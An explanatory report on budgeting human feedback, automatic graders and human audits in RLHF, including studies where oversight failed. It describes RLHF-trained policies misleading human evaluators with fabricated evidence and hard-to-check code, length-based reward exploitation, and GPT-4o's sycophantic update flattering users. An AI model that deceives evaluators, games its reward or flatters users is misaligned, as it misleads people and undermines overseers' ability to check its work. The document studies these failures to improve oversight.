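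The researchers took the human pairs from existing datasets and estimated their price at $1.30 each. For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts or posts and two responses to each, and a 32-billion-parameter model judged each pair 32 times. A synthetic pair cost 1.0 cent for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarisation. The repeated judging made up more than 98% of this cost, so judging each pair only once would be far cheaper.

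The researchers tested budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000 for both human and synthetic pairs, and $13,000 for human pairs only. For $100, a team gets 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness pairs. The researchers measured quality by how often an LLM judge preferred each trained model's responses to reference responses.

Most of the improvement from synthetic pairs came within the first few hundred dollars. More spending brought little benefit, and one model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. Models trained on the best human helpfulness data barely improved with budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000 they became competitive, and two of the three did better than with any amount of synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues tested no helpfulness budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may become competitive at a budget well below $13,000.

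Human data never caught up on summarisation. For one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, training on 230 human pairs lowered the win rate from 41% to 20%, and the rate only passed 41% at about 6,000 pairs.

Combining the two sources did not help either. The researchers divided $13,000 between human and synthetic pairs, spending 95% to 99% of it on human pairs, and no mixture beat the better source alone on average over two runs. For Llama-3.1-8B on summarisation, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that even when 95% of the money went to human pairs, the mixture contained nearly seven synthetic pairs for every human one.

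These mixtures pooled human-labeled and synthetic pairs without using human labels to correct the synthetic ones. RLTHF used targeted human corrections and came close to its reference labels with human labels on only 6–7% of the pairs. The failure of pooling is therefore little evidence about the value of an audit. The pooling study also had no reinforcement learning loop, so its models could not learn to exploit a reward, which is the behavior human audits are meant to catch.

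The LLM judge is another weakness, because it may share preferences with the model that labelled the synthetic pairs. Two of the researchers each checked 50 of its verdicts per task and agreed with it 66% to 78% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

The human price of $1.30 is also uncertain. It comes from a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues, who paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 conversations meant to provoke harmful responses. Banerjee and colleagues show that prices between $1.00 and $1.60 lead to the same conclusions, but $1.30 would buy less than a minute of an expert's time at Mercor's average rate. A lawyer's comparison costs $4.00, so 10,000 pairs would cost $40,000.

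Paying for human labels doesn't guarantee good ones. Models trained on SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, were less helpful than their untrained baselines. Reddit users vote for jokes as well as useful answers, and the comments don't read like an assistant's replies.

### How accurate an automatic grader needs to be

A team can also save money on the automatic grader. Plesner and colleagues screened 52 language models as graders and used 12 of them to train policies with GRPO. The tasks were medical questions from HealthBench and legal and financial questions from PRBench, which also uses rubrics. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then scored the trained policies, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

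Grading 1,000 responses cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model. Opus judged one criterion at a time and Gemma up to three, but most of the 296-fold difference came from the price per token. Policies trained with Gemma scored on average 1.0 point (out of 100) below those trained with the best grader for each test. When the least expensive grader with at least 80% accuracy was used instead, policies scored on average 2.7 points below the best. The largest gap was 6.2 points, on HealthBench, where the policy achieved less than half of the available improvement.

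The hard HealthBench questions show how unevenly accuracy translates into training results. In this table, F1 measures each grader's agreement with the three expensive models, and the other columns give the final scores of policies of three sizes:

| Grader used in training | F1 | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
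| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had the same F1 as graders, but training with one roughly doubled or tripled the policies' scores, while training with the other made every policy worse. LFM2 24B, the least accurate grader, improved the largest policy but ruined the smallest, whose responses shrank from about 800 tokens to one. A short trial run therefore seems a better test of a cheap grader than its agreement score.

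If these results hold more widely, a team would do better to spend money elsewhere than on a more accurate grader once a cheap one trains the model well. GRPO needs only the right relative scores within each group, which a grader can provide despite many individual errors. Even small runs have enough responses for the savings to reach thousands of dollars.

But the graders that scored the trained policies were also language models. If the cheap and expensive graders share a bias, training can exploit it and raise the final scores without improving the responses. On PRBench, responses grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly 4,900, close to the 5,000-token limit, whichever grader the researchers used. By the end, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of responses. Plesner and colleagues can't tell how much of the added length was useful, and readers might have preferred shorter, complete answers.

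Humans checked only 50 criteria. The three expensive graders all agreed on 81.5% of 454 criteria, and the researchers suggest asking people to settle the rest. That would take about 84 human verdicts, but it would miss every error that all three graders share. A random sample that includes unanimous verdicts would be more informative.

The size of the gaps is also uncertain because the researchers didn't repeat runs to measure chance variation, and they chose Gemma 4 26B as their example after seeing its results. They never trained a policy with any of the three expensive graders. The study is good evidence that some cheap graders can train policies that expensive models rate highly, but not that people would rate them highly.

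### A budget for 96,000 responses

Each update in these medical runs uses 120 prompts with 8 responses per prompt, so 100 updates produce 96,000 responses. Grading them all with Gemma 4 26B at $0.45 per 1,000 responses costs about $43. On the team's own hardware, the grading would take about 14 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU.

Suppose an expert needs ten minutes per response and costs the team $100 an hour. Reviewing 1% of the responses then takes 160 hours and costs $16,000, about 370 times as much as grading all of them automatically. These totals include the $43:

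| Share reviewed | Responses | Total, one reviewer each | Total, two reviewers each | Chance of including a fault found in 0.1% of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96 | $1,643 | $3,243 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 480 | $8,043 | $16,043 | 38% |
| 1% | 960 | $16,043 | $32,043 | 62% |
| 5% | 4,800 | $80,043 | $160,043 | 99% |
| 100% | 96,000 | $1.6 million | $3.2 million | 100% |

Human review accounts for most of the budget at every audit rate in the table, so halving the price of automatic grading would save almost nothing. However, grading the same responses with Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $12,800, and switching from it to Gemma would save enough for about 760 expert reviews. Combining a cheap grader with a human audit makes sense because those reviews could reveal biases that the two models share.

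For about $16,000, the team can review 960 responses once or 480 responses twice. Single reviews give a better estimate of the share of good responses, because a verdict on a new response reduces both sampling error and reviewer error, while a second verdict on the same response reduces only reviewer error. The team still needs some double reviews to learn how often its reviewers disagree. Repeating a tenth of the 960 reviews would add $1,600.

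Settling disagreements costs more. If two reviewers judge all 960 responses and disagree on 29% of them, the disagreement rate among the GDPval experts, a third verdict on each disputed response brings the total to about $36,700.

The hourly price matters as much as the audit rate. If reviewers earn $100 an hour and the supplier keeps 30% to 40% of the client's payment, reviewing 1% of the responses once costs about $23,000 to $27,000. If the client paid $500 an hour for oncologists, the same reviews would cost $80,000.

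### How long the verdicts take

Adding reviewers shortens the wait, but each person can do only a limited amount of careful work in a day. In *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), annotators looked for contradictions between peer reviews of scientific papers. They took 30 to 40 minutes per pair of reviews and could work at most six hours a day, so each person could complete at most 9 to 12 pairs a day.

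With the same daily limit, five experts would need a little over five days to finish the 160 hours of review in the 1% audit, or almost eleven days if two people judged each response. Recruiting and training the experts, settling disagreements and refitting the grader would take more time. If the training run takes two days, the five experts can finish at most 360 of the 960 reviews before it ends. The team could use verdicts that arrive after that to choose a checkpoint or improve the next run, but not to change the current one.

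Pausing training until the verdicts arrive means they still apply to the current policy, but it leaves the hardware idle. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, eight GPUs would cost about $3,100 over that time, much less than the review itself. A thousand GPUs would cost about $384,000. A small project can therefore afford to pause, while a large one would probably keep training and accept that the verdicts become less useful as the policy changes.

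The team could also spread the 960 reviews over the run in ten batches of 96 for the same total price. Five experts could finish each batch in about half a day. The team can estimate the share of acceptable responses from one batch only to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to notice a 20-point fall between batches. It can then combine all ten batches to look for rarer faults.

### Choosing more informative comparisons

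A team that collects comparisons can also save money by choosing the pairs well. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated this with 100 items of known quality. The usual approach pairs items at random and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, works like a chess tournament, updating each item's rating after every round and using the ratings to choose the next pairs. It favours pairs with a high value of

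p × (1 − p)

where p is the estimated probability that the first item wins. An even match scores 0.25 and a match with a 90% favourite scores 0.09, because people already know roughly how the second one will end.

The method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to do better. That is about 86% fewer comparisons, which at $1.30 each reduces the cost from about $22,750 to about $3,250.

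Real savings would probably be smaller. The simulated reviewers chose between items using nearly the same formula the method uses to predict their choices. Real reviewers may also be slower and less consistent on close pairs, which the method tends to select. The simulation ranks 100 items on a single scale, whereas preference data often contains only two responses per prompt, so there is no choice of which pair to compare.

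The method also adds delay. A team can send out random pairs all at once, but Swiss InfoGain uses the results of each round to choose the pairs for the next. If each item appears once per round, 2,500 comparisons of 100 items would take 50 rounds, or ten weeks at one round per working day.

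## Studies and incidents in which human review missed the error or came too late

Training can make a policy's mistakes harder to see, and reviewers may not be working as the team expects. Either problem could make the estimates of cost and delay wrong, because they assume that a reviewer who takes enough time usually reaches the right verdict.

### Reviewers misled after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained policies on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, based on the QuALITY dataset, the policy received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, picked one and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program that had to pass about 34 tests.

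The training rewards imitated human judgement. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

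People then judged responses from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer. The ten programmers, all students, had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong responses accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
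| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The policies' true accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, the readers did worse than they would have by guessing between the two answers.

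The approval rate plus the rate of wrong verdicts equals the share of programs that are correct plus twice the share that are wrong but approved. If accuracy stayed constant, the share of programs that were wrong but approved therefore rose by (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14 percentage points, which accounts for the whole rise in approval.

Evaluators worked at least as hard after the policies were trained as before. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained reading policy argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. The trained programming policy wrote tangled code, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained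 policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but typically failed an evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true answers. These policies' wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the damage.

The size of the effect probably depends on the set-up. A 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed, so nobody could read it properly in three minutes. QuALITY's answer key came from people with no time limit, which suggests that slower review would have caught many of these errors. The reading policy was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which was built to read 4,096 tokens at once, so it may have seen only part of many passages. A policy can still learn to argue better without being able to find the answer. Both policies were also far weaker than current models.

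Adding reviewers could have made matters worse. Suppose each reviewer independently has the same chance of accepting any given wrong answer. A majority vote of nine reviewers would then accept 29% of wrong answers at the 41% individual rate from before training, but 83% at the 65% rate from after training.

Later evidence suggests the same thing, although it doesn't come from a repeat of the experiment. Shao and colleagues found that their proof-writing policy's mistakes became harder for experts to find as the policy improved. In 2025, users of a commercial chatbot approved of an update that the chatbot's developer withdrew within days.

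### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. They included fresher data, changes to how the model used memory, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

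An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 30% of the reward, the honest answer wins by 0.64 to 0.62. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.62, so a small change in the weights can reverse the direction of training. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights or a training run without the user-rating signal, so its explanation remains a plausible early assessment.

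Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Expert testers didn't name sycophancy as a problem, but some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite these impressions because of the positive signals from users.

The user test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users who reward flattery in training will probably reward it in the test as well. Ziegler and colleagues had already warned in 2019 that testing a policy on the labellers who trained it shows only that the policy fits those labellers' judgements. The expert testers were a more independent check, and their doubts proved justified.

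By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the update had a problem. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Human review caught the problem, but only after millions of people had probably used the update.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before release. Finally, it committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when user tests look good. This commitment addresses the failure most directly, since testers had sensed that the model was off and the company overruled them. However, such a vague sense will sometimes be a false alarm, and OpenAI gave no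 rule for telling when.

### A reversed reward found after the run

Human reviewers can also give correct judgments in time and still fail to stop a bad run. While training GPT-2 to continue text in a chosen style, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write what people liked least. Reversing the reward would normally produce gibberish, because it also turns the KL penalty into a bonus for unusual text. This bug reversed the penalty's sign a second time, so the penalty still kept the writing fluent.

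"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) describes a training run in which a bug flipped the sign of the reward. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

The labellers could see the fault but had no way to act on it. A larger audit would not have helped, because a person needs to read only two or three responses to notice an obvious fault that appears in nearly all of them. The researchers suggested a mechanism like the cord in Toyota's factories that lets any worker stop the assembly line. A team could also pause training automatically when human approval falls sharply while the reward rises. Either would cost far less than a wasted run, but someone would have to read a few responses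 during training.

### Reviewers who used AI

By 2026, OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors summarised what the user wanted, then rated and criticised several possible replies (Cox, 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'*). Part of their job was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

Some contractors on OpenAI projects had a language model do this sort of work for them. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time", and another admitted using AI and shared an apparent termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told 404 Media that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

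The report can't show how common the practice is because it relies on a few anonymous sources and the firms know only about the people they catch. Some of OpenAI's projects have more than ten thousand contractors, so even a low rate could affect many labels.

When reviewers secretly use a model to produce their labels, an audit can miss the automatic grader's errors even if the labels are mostly accurate, because the model may make the same mistakes as the grader. Suppose the grader picks the worse response in 10% of pairs, and a quarter of the supposedly human labels come from a model with the same faults. The audit would then measure an error rate of only 7.5%, even if all the other labels were correct. Collecting more labels in the same way would reduce the random error in this estimate, but the estimate would still be too low.

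Careless reviewers make a grader look less accurate than it is. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst. If a tenth of the labels are random and the rest are right, a grader with a 10% error rate will appear to have a 14% error rate.

Having two people judge each response exposes random choices, because the pair will often disagree, but it misses copying when both consult the same model. Those reviewers will agree unusually often, and a team that measures quality by agreement may conclude that they are its best workers.

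Hidden test items, which are responses with known answers mixed into ordinary work, can also fail to catch reviewers who secretly use a language model. In the study of the word "they" described earlier, the best model was much more accurate than the people who passed the quality filter, so a reviewer who relied on it would have passed almost any test. The test items therefore need to include cases that the automatic grader and similar models are known to get wrong. A reviewer who copies the models' answers would fail nearly all of these, while a careful person should get many of them right.

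The contractors who check other contractors' work look for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and very fast completion as signs of AI use. They can't use AI-detection tools, which their instructions describe as unreliable, and they are told not to reveal what made them suspicious. They also can't use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation.

A total ban on AI and search tools makes sense for an audit, but using them openly can improve training labels, as it did for Skywork's annotators. Audit labels need to be independent of the grader as well as accurate, so a team should at least record which tools each reviewer used.

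### When experts and models both struggle

For some tasks, neither the grader nor the reviewer is reliable. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied one such task, choosing between proposals for AI safety research. A language model wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, four per question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

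Before discussion, the researchers' preferences between proposals agreed only 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose to 68% after discussion when they kept only strongly confident judgements. Most of the gain seems to come from this selection. Across all confidence levels, agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion. Among strongly confident judgements, it rose from 59% to 68%, but this could be chance, since there were only 65 to 76 such comparisons at each stage. Strongly confident judgements made up less than a fifth of the total.

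Using only the judgements that reviewers are confident in might not work when the policy has been trained to please people. In the reading task, Wen and colleagues found that this training led more people to accept wrong answers with complete confidence.

The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores matched that preference in an estimated 77% of pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it in 60%, and the others were close to chance. These pairs were unusually clear cases, and because there were so few, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

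A grader this weak adds almost nothing to a human audit. If the better proposal is equally likely to come first or second, 60% agreement means a correlation of about 0.2. By the limit described earlier, 200 expert labels combined with unlimited model verdicts would be about as informative as 208 expert labels alone.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given the overall figure, this implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. Both proposals in those pairs answer the same question, so they resemble GRPO's comparisons. The models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to focus on it. Removing the question raised accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs out of 18.

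A grader can also give accurate scores and still rank responses badly. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), a study of scientific proposals, GPT-4.1's scores differed from a human panel's average by 0.48 points, compared with 0.57 for an individual reviewer. But when proposals addressed the same question, GPT-4.1 matched the panel's ranking less well than individual reviewers did. A grader can get this result by scoring most proposals near the average, which keeps errors small but does little to identify the best proposal. GRPO depends on the ranking, so a team should check ranking accuracy separately.

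More time and better tools might help the human side. A commenter on *TASTE* at LessWrong, a discussion site, estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the schedule in the paper gives the same figure. The commenter argued that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Baig and colleagues classified the causes of disagreement from recordings of the discussions:

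| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a quarter of the disagreements come from misreadings and gaps in knowledge, which careful rereading and a literature search could settle. Another 44% come from different expectations and priorities, and would probably remain however long the reviewers took. These cases may have no single correct label, so a team has to decide whose judgement the policy should follow.

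### AI critics

A language model can also help reviewers by pointing out possible faults and leaving the verdict to them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticisms to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

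Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested another option, debate between two models, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The models argued for opposite answers to questions from QuALITY before judges who couldn't read the passages. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The readers misled by the trained policy had heard only one side of the argument, so an opposing case might have helped them too.

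How much a critic helps an audit depends on whether it finds the faults that the grader misses. Suppose a grader has passed 40 bad responses, and reviewers working alone would catch 60% of them, or 24. A critic that independently points out 80% of faults would raise this to about 37, if reviewers always recognise a fault once they see it described. But if the critic resembles the grader, it might point out only 10% of the faults that the grader missed. The reviewers would then catch about 26, even though the critic might find 80% of faults in an ordinary test.

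Such a critic could do harm if reviewers check less carefully when it reports no problem. If their own detection rate drops from 60% to 40%, they would catch only about 18 of the 40. A critic from a different developer may overlap less with the grader, but models from different developers can share biases, such as a preference for long answers.

A team can measure these effects by asking reviewers for a verdict before and after they see the criticism. The first verdicts remain an independent check on the grader, and any changes in the second show what the critic adds. The test should use mistakes the grader has actually made, because artificial faults can be misleading. Earlier researchers had used a probe of a model's internal activations to detect deliberately planted flaws in programs almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues found that this kind of probe did little better than chance on wrong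 programs that ordinary training had produced.
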